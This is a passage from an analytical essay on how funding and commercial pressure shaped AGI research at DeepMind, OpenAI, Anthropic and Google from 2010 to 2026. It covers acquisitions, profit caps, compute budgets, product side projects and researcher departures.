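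In early 2023 Intrinsic laid off 40 people, nearly 20% of its employees, according to The Information. Alphabet moved the company into Google in March 2026, and George had left DeepMind by then. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera co-founder McCaleb (2026) announced that George would direct AGI research at the Astera Institute, a non-profit with more than $1 billion committed to the work over a decade. McCaleb argues that commercial investors concentrate on enlarging one kind of model and neglect ideas from the brain. Vicarious, which was built on such ideas, is a partial exception because private investors put $250 million into it.

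### When was a product on-path?

Voss's decision to strip out his hand-written rules suggests a way to test whether product work also advances general AI. If a company deleted everything it had written for particular customers, and the remaining general system was better than it had been before the product began, the work was at least partly progress toward general AI. Voss used the stripped engine as the foundation for his new system, so something of value remained. But he then began teaching it at the level of a small child, which suggests that much of its skill in customer service was lost with the rules.

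The virtual dogs do better on this check than Novamente's financial software, and the Hong Kong grants do best because they paid for work on the shared system. Some of that work later fell out of use, but this also happens in research without customers. Making language models cheaper did little to advance Hawkins's theory of the cortex. The robots at Vicarious are the hardest case to judge. They could have exposed weaknesses in the company's vision system that recognizing letters never would. But Alphabet was able to send the robotics staff to one company and most of the remaining researchers to another, so by then the two groups probably no longer depended much on each other.

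A product can also stop advancing the research without anyone deciding that it should. Grok began as a test of a theory about prediction. Once its predictions were good enough for customers and the main difficulty was their databases, improving the product became separate work from improving the theory. Webmind had reached the same point when simpler programs replaced its engine. A founder could watch for this by checking at each release whether the worst remaining fault is in the general system or in something built around it.

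A product that fails this check can still be worth having if it leaves money for research. Software that can be sold repeatedly has an advantage over consulting, where earning more usually requires more staff. Licensing can be better still, because another company does the selling and support. Numenta's licence for Grok freed its staff from most of that work, though the company did not say how much research the income could pay for.

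## DeepMind and OpenAI seek protection from investors, 2010 to 2022

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI didn't want to rely on spin-off products for money, so they looked for backers rich enough to pay for years of AGI research before there was anything to sell. Google bought DeepMind. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a company that limited what its investors could earn.

### DeepMind finds a buyer

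Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer with a PhD in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis looked for an investor who already wanted AGI, and chose Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire who had said he worried that advanced AI would take too long to arrive. According to Hodson's magazine profile *DeepMind and Google* (2019), which is based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak at a conference Thiel funded, mainly for the chance to talk to him for a minute.

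At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about chess, particularly the bishop and the knight, which have equal value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023).

An investor like Thiel was unlikely to demand a narrow product, but he could still stop investing. By late 2012 he had decided not to put more money into DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis.

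Accounts differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson reports that it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. The LessWrong post describes increasingly uncomfortable funding constraints and a founder who disliked spending time raising money. Both may be right, since a company can have enough cash for now and still face years of fundraising. DeepMind would have had to build and sell the games, and Hassabis had already run a games studio that closed after several disappointing releases.

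Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million, and the early investors made a 5,000% return. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, under which DeepMind would stay in London and operate separately, with access to Google's cash and computers. Hodson also reports a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave an ethics board control of any AGI DeepMind built. One source said that all three founders sat on the board.

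### What Google paid for

Google got some practical work from DeepMind. DeepMind (2018) lists features that saved battery power on Android phones, synthetic voices for Google's assistant and lower energy use in data centres. Some insiders told Hodson that DeepMind exaggerated the data-centre savings, since Google had already used algorithms for this purpose. A team that specialised in working with Google also improved app recommendations in its Play Store, according to DeepMind (2019). But this team was separate from the main laboratory, and its projects had no direct connection with the AGI research, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports splitting the work in this way.

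DeepMind's accounts show how much it cost its owner:

| Year | Revenue (£m) | Profit or loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −282 or −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |

Hodson gives the smaller loss for 2017, and City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* gives the larger. Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* that Google also waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019.

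DeepMind's customers were Google and other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, so its sudden profit in 2020 doesn't mean it had found a market. TechTalks mentions a suggestion that the rise in revenue was "creative accounting", and warns that depending on Google's purchases could push DeepMind toward research that pays quickly.

The accounts for the following years make the first explanation more likely. Revenue was about 6% above expenses in 2020, 9% above in 2021 and 7% above in 2022. When expenses fell by £244 million in 2022, revenue fell by £284 million, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023). Alphabet seems to have been paying DeepMind's costs plus a small margin, whatever its researchers were doing. If so, the jump in revenue isn't evidence that they had moved to Google's products. Neither the revenue nor the profit shows how DeepMind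 divided its staff between applied work and AGI research.

Google promised in writing to support DeepMind for at least another 12 months, which let the directors treat the company as a going concern. That is a shorter runway than the NYU guide recommends for a start-up, but support from one of the world's richest companies was much safer than a start-up's bank balance, as long as Google remained willing to give it.

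### Games and proteins

DeepMind spent much of this money on games. Its founders began with Atari video games because these were far more manageable than general intelligence, according to Fast Company. Their main method was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that raise its score. Games suit this method because they provide a clear score and a program can play them much faster than people do. Hassabis called games "just our training domain" in O'Reilly's *Chapter 8. Demis Hassabis*.

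Games were also good publicity. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and 280 million people watched. Hodson suggests that such successes helped DeepMind show Alphabet what it was worth. Hassabis had already talked in 1997 about building a champion Go program, so the idea didn't come from Google. He also liked games. A profile in The Times describes him working until 4am on what he called research, and admitting that much of it over the previous couple of weeks had been analysing chess matches.

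DeepMind's work after AlphaGo is the best evidence that the games were more than a side problem or an advertisement. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. In 2017 DeepMind removed those records and the features designed for Go, and the resulting program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. It played Go better than the original AlphaGo. Voss's engine, by contrast, seems to have lost much of its skill when he removed its hand-written rules.

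AlphaZero was still far from a general mind. Hodson points out that DeepMind's program for the Atari game Breakout would fail if someone moved the on-screen paddle slightly, and that few real problems come with a score. Some researchers at DeepMind and Google doubted that this route could lead to AGI. DeepMind teams competed on an internal leaderboard to master virtual worlds, so a laboratory without outside customers could still have the benchmark problem that Voss and Jovanović describe.

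AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, won an international competition in 2018 and 2020. Its designers built a good deal of biology into it, and it could only predict protein shapes. It used the transformer's attention mechanism, so it benefited from general methods more than it contributed to them. It was narrow as AGI research, but it was not a diversion, because DeepMind had always planned to use AI to solve other problems. Protein folding was perhaps a little early, since DeepMind had planned to solve intelligence first.

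DeepMind's researchers chose to put so much effort into games, and no known demand from Google explains the choice. It may have caused DeepMind to lose its lead. According to the LessWrong post, around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how predictably AI models improve with more data and computing power, and it fell behind for a while.

### The talks about independence

Google seldom interfered with DeepMind's core research, but it took over work closer to the market. In November 2018 it announced that its new health division would absorb DeepMind Health. That group had made Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when patients were getting worse. DeepMind's partner hospitals received three days' notice. This fits Aghion and colleagues' prediction that managers step in as a product gets closer to market.

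Ten people familiar with Hassabis's time at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders sought to isolate DeepMind from corporate interference. The investor Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion toward making it independent of Google, and lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). DeepMind's expenses in 2019 were £717 million, or roughly $900 million, so Hoffman's pledge would have covered little more than a year at that rate. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed other investors or something to sell.

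*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reported that DeepMind's options for gaining more independence from Google included a partial spin-out. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal story, described another option, a legal structure like a non-profit's. The founders argued that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in April 2021 and said that an ethics board made up mostly of its own executives would review DeepMind's work.

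By the end of 2022 none of DeepMind's founders was a director of the British company, and other Alphabet companies formally employed its staff. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The sale had given DeepMind about nine years of ample funding and much freedom to choose its research, but its founders never secured lasting control over who could use the results. The essay *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Google broke a condition of the sale when it let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons.

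### OpenAI's first promise

OpenAI was founded in December 2015, partly out of fear that a single company might own AGI. Its backers included Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Hoffman and Thiel. In its opening announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and said it would encourage researchers to publish their work. The backers committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. However, OpenAI said in 2024 that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

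Like DeepMind, OpenAI began with reinforcement learning. One team trained five programs to play the complex video game Dota 2 together, and another taught a robot hand to manipulate objects. The two projects shared a learning algorithm and much of their code, which suggests both were developing a general method. The Dota project ended after its programs beat the world champions in April 2019. The hand solved a Rubik's Cube later that year, but by 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, explained that robotics lacked data, while other fields had plenty and were advancing quickly.

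This sounds like a change of plan for a good reason, and no funder is known to have demanded it. But text was one of the fields with plenty of data, and a program that writes is much easier to sell than a robot hand. By 2020 OpenAI's scientific and commercial interests favoured the same work, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the decision.

OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, according to AI Business (2019). At that rate, roughly $32 million a year, $1 billion would have lasted about three decades. But its researchers had noticed that the most dramatic results in AI used the most computing power, and they decided to scale up much faster than planned, which they expected to require billions of dollars. Musk, the largest early donor, had cut back his support and left the board in early 2018. OpenAI also had to pay for cloud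 computing, while rival laboratories could use their parent companies' data centres.

### Limiting the investors' profit

A non-profit can't sell shares, so in March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company whose investors could earn a profit up to a fixed limit. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times the sum invested (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their stake would otherwise have paid $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the non-profit.

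Few investments return enough to reach OpenAI's limit of 100 times the amount invested. DeepMind's early investors made about 50 times their money, so they would have kept all of it under these terms. Sequoia's $12.5 million investment in Google returned 320 times as much, or $4 billion. Under OpenAI's limit, Sequoia would have kept $1.25 billion and the non-profit would have received the other $2.75 billion.

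The limit could therefore direct a very large sum to the non-profit if OpenAI built AGI, but it did little to reduce commercial pressure before then. Until investors reach their limit, they gain from each extra dollar of profit as they would in any other company. A low limit might even make them less patient, because an investor who can earn at most five times their money has little reason to wait for AGI if ordinary products could return that much sooner. OpenAI negotiated later limits with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said they were in "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. OpenAI abandoned the limits in its 2025 restructuring.

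OpenAI relied on its governance rules to protect the research. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came first even if they lost their entire investment, and a large purple box in the agreements warned them of this.

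In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI.

### Microsoft and the first product

Four months later, in July, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI acknowledged that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but said this "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling anything short of AGI. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, as saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology. Brockman said Microsoft had a significant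 minority stake, but OpenAI would not disclose the limit on Microsoft's profit.

The deal left OpenAI's board in charge and gave Microsoft no rights to AGI. But OpenAI now needed Microsoft's computers for its research, and some of the $1 billion would go back to Microsoft to pay for them. OpenAI could refuse Microsoft a particular licence, but it would have been much harder to refuse every licence and then ask for more money.

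In June 2020, 15 months after saying that it would focus exclusively on research, OpenAI released a commercial product. This was a programming interface (API) that let other companies send text to its language model GPT-3 and pay for the text it produced. OpenAI said that sales would help fund its research and that keeping the model on its own servers would make misuse easier to stop.

The interface was a diversion by the standard of the March 2019 plan, but it was also a good example of an on-path product. Customers used one general model for many different jobs, so OpenAI didn't have to build a separate system for each. OpenAI also used some of their requests to improve the model, by training InstructGPT, a version released in January 2022 that was better at following instructions.

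Commercial needs had a clearer effect on openness. In 2015, OpenAI had promised to encourage publication and share any patents with the world. It published a long paper about GPT-3 but not the model, and in September 2020 it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying technology. OpenAI also kept the model private out of concern about misuse, but that doesn't explain why Microsoft should have special access.

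### The founders of Anthropic leave

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research, left in December 2020. The next year he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues, including leading members of the GPT-3 team. Dario Amodei has denied that they left in protest at the Microsoft deal or at the sale of products, as many people assumed, pointing out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself.

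In interviews in 2023 and 2024, he said the group shared the beliefs that models would keep improving with more computing power and that making them safe would take additional work. He also said it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own. By his account, the group objected to how OpenAI's leaders made decisions, including those about commercial work, and not to commerce itself. Anthropic was selling its own models by then, so it would have been awkward for him to call selling them a mistake. But he had worked on the product he supposedly left to avoid, which gives his account some support.

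### A research preview

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could talk to one of its language models. The company called it a research preview and said it wanted to learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses from users. The technical advance was modest. Developers had been able to use similar models through the programming interface for months, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with much the same method as InstructGPT, by having people rate the model's answers.

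The description was reasonable, since users would find faults that a small team of testers would miss. Nothing suggests that an investor had demanded a hit. But ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, and OpenAI had to pay for the computing power used in every answer. Altman wrote that week that the costs were eye-watering and that the company would have to charge users at some point.

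## Product competition inside the largest labs, 2023 to 2026

Altman found a way to charge for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's revenue reached $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, took these figures from audited accounts that the Financial Times also checked. The operating loss also grew, from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion, so OpenAI needed its investors more than it had before it sold anything. By early 2026 investors valued the company at $500 billion, and its managers had to persuade them that future revenue would justify the price. Investors wanted growth, but no known contract obliged OpenAI to build a particular product, and the managers chose how to pursue that growth.

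### A year of new products

*A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) lists the many projects OpenAI pursued at once in 2025. In January OpenAI began hiring for a new robotics programme, having closed its first one by 2021. In May it announced a family of devices with Jony Ive, who led the design of the iPhone. In September it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, and a checkout for buying goods inside ChatGPT. That month it also said it would build a jobs website. In October it released a web browser called Atlas.

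Altman compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups" inside the company. Unlike separate startups, however, OpenAI's projects shared the same computers. Current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that managers often moved computing power between teams at short notice and that the company's direction was hard to follow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*. The Sora team was part of the research department even though it had to ship one of the company's most prominent products.

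In March 2019, OpenAI promised to work exclusively on new technology. By that standard, the checkout, the browser and the jobs site were all diversions. These products could use the general model, but selling groceries through it taught researchers little about improving it. Robotics is harder to classify, since OpenAI had worked on it before there were any customers. Little is known about how much work moved to these projects. Rumage cites reports of 200 engineers working on the devices and 100 people collecting data to teach a robotic arm household tasks, such as folding laundry.

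### The code red and the computing credits

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude was also getting much better at writing code. In December Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT.

In February 2026 the Financial Times described how OpenAI's priorities had changed, based on interviews with ten current and former employees. The Irish Times also ran the report, under the title *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people said that in the preceding months, those who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because managers saw their work as less relevant to ChatGPT.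 One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

Giving researchers only some of the chips they request can be almost as bad as refusing the request. Suppose a researcher needs 1,000 chips for 30 days to test a new training method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, puts the usual rental price of a leading chip at about $2 an hour, so the test would cost about $1.44 million. With only 100 chips, the test would take 300 days, and the model it was meant to improve would probably be out of date by then.

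OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But a team training language models can always use more chips, so a small project has to justify using chips that could go to the main model. One former senior employee said OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but made it so hard to get resources that people doing it felt like second-class citizens.

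These accounts are anonymous, and people who have lost an argument over resources may exaggerate how unfair it was. But the accounts agree with one another, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, did not address the refused requests in his published reply. He rejected the general picture and said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment". He mentioned hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves, and argued that releasing products improved the science by providing faster feedback.

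The report links three departures to the change, but only Jerry Tworek's clearly concerned the route to AGI. Andrea Vallone had led research on how models should behave, and two people said she had been given an "impossible" job of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that his team was moving from impartial research toward work that promoted the company.

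### Tworek and continual learning

Jerry Tworek spent nearly seven years at OpenAI, where he helped build GPT-4 and led the team responsible for the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He left in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*, he told colleagues that he hoped to pursue research that would be difficult inside the company. He later founded his own.

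Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new data without losing what one already knows. A standard language model doesn't do this. Its developers stop training it before release, and if they later train it on new material, it may get worse at things it could do before. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Tworek was therefore asking to work on a known gap between current systems and general intelligence, which is hard to dismiss as a side problem.

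People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders turned down his requests for more staff and computing power, and that this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's particular scientific approach and thought the existing language-model design was more promising.

If that is right, Pachocki was doing his job. Even a laboratory with no customers has to choose between approaches, and its chief scientist has to turn down some senior colleagues' ideas. But ChatGPT ran on the approach Pachocki preferred, so his scientific judgement and the company's commercial interest favoured the same decision. OpenAI's move away from robotics in 2021 raised the same difficulty.

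A disagreement about Tworek's method can't explain why people on quite different projects had trouble getting credits. A general belief in language models could explain it, and so could the competition with Google. A case in which OpenAI refused a project that its chief scientist believed in would help distinguish these two explanations, but none has come to light.

Later results don't settle who was right about the science. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when testers preserved its reasoning between requests, which suggests that better memory can improve a language model a good deal without a new design. But Tworek wanted to change the model's knowledge itself, and saving its notes for it to reread doesn't do that.

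### How much computing goes to research

Chen's statement can be partly checked, because investors' documents and company accounts separate computing for research and development (R&D) from inference, or running a finished model for users. For 2024, Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI had spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so doubled it to $2 billion. That brings R&D to $5 billion of a $6.8 billion total, or 74%.

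Most of this went on research, experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of the models that OpenAI released. Epoch estimates that the run for GPT-4.5, one of the largest, used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, 70,000 chips running for 120 days would cost about $400 million, or 8% of the R&D total. This partly supports Chen, but many of the experiments prepare for the next commercial model, and the figures don't separate them from work that may be useful in ten years.

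Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates divide OpenAI's computing for 2025 roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Epoch also cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D computing that year, and Sacra, which publishes research for investors, puts inference at $8.4 billion. Spending on research computing had nearly doubled, but its share had fallen because spending on inference had grown more than fourfold. Basic AI research had followed much the same pattern during the Strategic Computing Initiative.

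OpenAI's plans for 2026 would raise the research share again. The Decoder reports that it intended to spend $32 billion on training that year, and Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. For comparison, Epoch AI has compiled figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents for their January 2026 share listings. The listing documents are the most reliable of these sources.

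| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $8.4 billion | 52% |
| OpenAI, 2026 (plan, training only) | $32 billion | $14.1 billion | 69% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

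A company can have a high research share because it has few customers, not because it protects research from them. This is the main reason Z.ai's share is the highest in the table, as its revenue was only $27 million in those six months. The share also tends to fall when a product succeeds, even if researchers keep all their chips.

OpenAI's accounts give a somewhat higher R&D figure for 2025 than Epoch does. OpenAI recorded as R&D $10.59 billion, or 62%, of the $17.2 billion it owed Microsoft for services that year. As a share of all its spending, including salaries, R&D fell from 63% in 2024 to 56% in 2025. Sales and marketing grew fastest, from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion.

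So Chen was right, or nearly right, if he meant all R&D. But he said "long-term, foundational research", and on Epoch's even split for 2025, that could account for most computing only if hardly any R&D went toward the next commercial model. His hundreds of independent projects don't change this, because 300 of them, each costing as much as the hypothetical test above, would use $432 million of computing a year, less than 5% of the 2025 research total. OpenAI could therefore have spent most of its computing on research and still refused Tworek.

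Competition can also affect how researchers use the resources they have. Epoch thinks OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although it probably used more for development as a whole. OpenAI was getting large gains from the later stages of training, but scaling those stages up further would have taken more time. Epoch suspects that market pressure kept OpenAI from taking that time. Spending categories would not show this effect, because a shorter run and a longer one both count as R&D.

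*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from the listing document Anthropic published in October 2026, that computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. That is 48 cents for each dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in 2025 on Epoch's figures. Inference alone had taken about 60 cents of each dollar in 2025, so serving customers must have become much cheaper. The document doesn't make clear how Anthropic divided the $5.6 billion between research and serving customers.

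The document does show a newer source of pressure. Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on computing and infrastructure, under contracts lasting one to 20 years. That is nearly 12 years of revenue at its second-quarter rate. Founders of earlier AI companies worried about whether an investor would fund the next round, whereas Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whether or not its research goes well, and it can hardly do so without selling a great deal. Three of those suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also its investors, customers and competitors.

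### The side quests

Anthropic had grown partly by leaving out image, audio and video generation and concentrating on coding and business customers. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI couldn't afford to be "distracted by side quests". Altman and Chen began reviewing what to cut.

OpenAI shut down Sora first, about six months after the app launched. Sora had briefly topped Apple's download chart and reached about a million users, but later lost more than half of them. OpenAI also dropped the shopping checkout and indefinitely paused a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* connects Sora's closure with a possible stock market listing, since the app was expensive and unprofitable and had drawn complaints about deepfakes and copyright.

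One source told the Wall Street Journal that Sora was losing $1 million a day, which would be $365 million a year, or about 2% of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025. The saving was small for OpenAI, but Rumage notes that video generation also used computing power the company needed for its latest model. Freeing employees' attention may have mattered as much. Simo complained that fragmentation was slowing the company down and making it harder to reach the quality it wanted.

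In April OpenAI broke up OpenAI for Science, a team less than a year old that worked on using the company's models for scientific research, and moved the work into other research groups. The team's leader, Kevin Weil, left the company. The breakup left the team's members without a manager whose main job was to argue for science when executives allocated computing credits, though it didn't necessarily end their research. The team had also been partly a product effort, since it made software for scientists.

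Most of the side quests were products that OpenAI had started in order to grow. A year later, competition with Anthropic persuaded it to drop them. The cuts removed many distractions, which an engineer hoping to work on AGI might have welcomed. But managers were judging projects by how much they helped ChatGPT and business customers, and by that standard a long-range research project looks much like a failed shopping feature, because both use computing power and neither will bring in money within the year.

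Sora was both a research project and a consumer product. When OpenAI introduced the underlying model in 2024, it presented video generation as a way to build simulators of the physical world, which many researchers think a general system needs. The company then put the model into an app with a feed like TikTok's. Closing the app removed an expensive distraction, but it also removed the most obvious commercial reason to give that research chips.

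The work OpenAI kept was closer to its stated plan than much of what it had cut. Chen described the company's research as leading toward an automated researcher, which would have to write a lot of code. A coding tool may therefore advance that plan in a way that a shopping checkout doesn't. This holds only if Pachocki is right that improved language models will be enough for general intelligence. If it needs something like Tworek's continual learning, concentrating on code could take the company faster in the wrong direction.

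OpenAI did not apply the new focus very strictly. In early April, weeks after Simo's warning, it bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show. Around the same time Simo, by then head of AGI deployment, took medical leave and Greg Brockman took over the product teams, as Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* reported.

Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch* reports that Simo gave up the job that summer because her illness had worsened. It lists at least six other prominent people who left in 2026, including Tworek and Weil. The list is weak evidence of a revolt by researchers, since Simo's reason was medical and one of the others had run sales to businesses. Around the time Simo stepped down, OpenAI retired the Atlas browser and moved its coding tool into the main ChatGPT app.

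OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, and Sacra reports that by mid-August its annualized revenue had grown another 35% since the start of July. New models came out in the same months, so the growth can't be attributed entirely to the narrower focus. OpenAI also entered a new business during this time, advertising, which by August was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

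OpenAI still depended on its funders. A July presentation forecast that from 2026 to 2030 the company would spend $278 billion more cash than it took in (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It put computing and infrastructure spending at $856 billion over the period, and forecast that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. To carry out these plans, OpenAI will have to keep showing investors rapid growth for years.

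### Google merges its laboratories

Google declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. It then had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain, which had invented the transformer, and DeepMind, which had made AlphaGo. They trained separate language models and competed for the same computers. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged them under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist. The two laboratories' first big joint project was Gemini, which Google built to compete with ChatGPT.

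Ending the duplication made sense even for someone who cared only about AGI, because it put more chips and people behind a single general model. But it also made Hassabis responsible for a product that Google needed urgently. His founders' agreement with Google had kept DeepMind apart from the rest of the company, and after the merger he ran the team that much of Google's business depended on.

Google also restricted what its researchers could publish. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Dean told staff to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and requiring more people to approve them. One scientist said they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer paper under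 these rules. DeepMind still published many papers, and its caution is understandable, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on the transformer after Google published it.

A rule restricting publication takes away something researchers value, even if it reassigns no one. The biologists Scott Stern studied accepted lower pay for jobs that encouraged them to publish. If AI researchers feel the same way, Google's rule made its laboratory more like other employers and gave its staff less reason to refuse a better offer.

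*Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who jointly led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, and that John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week. Both companies were competing just as hard for customers, so it is unlikely that either researcher left to escape commercial pressure.

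Dean's departure in August is a better example. After 27 years at Google, he left to start Discovery Loop with three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The founders set Discovery Loop up as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

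Nobody at Google is known to have stopped Dean from doing this research, and Alphabet invested in the new company and agreed to supply it with computing power. Cade Metz of the New York Times, in comments collected by The Week's *Google* (2026), gave the simpler explanation that venture capitalists were offering a lot of money and Dean had the chance to run his own company. Bernstein's finding that inventors become more likely to leave after a company goes public does little to explain Dean's departure, because Google had been public for 22 years.

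On the day Dean's exit became public, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with more time for AGI strategy and for Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and Gemini, and reports to Pichai. At the time, Google's next main model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late.

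The new arrangement can be read as a way to protect long-range work, since Hassabis no longer has to divide his time between a product schedule and research that may take years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests a similar division of work. Hassabis told staff that he thought AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical. The change can also be read as the end of his control over the laboratory he founded. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg wrote that people close to DeepMind suspected a falling-out, and that Hassabis had always seemed to be a scientist paying lip service to business. Arjun Kharpal of CNBC thought the change meant more attention to making money from AI and less to ambitious long shots.

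Which of these readings is right depends on how much staff and computing power Hassabis can still direct, which Google has not disclosed. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of about 1.6 million leading chips at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its computers between the laboratory, cloud customers and its own products. By December 2026 Google had released Gemini 4, which put it back among the leaders.

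### Meta and the decline of FAIR

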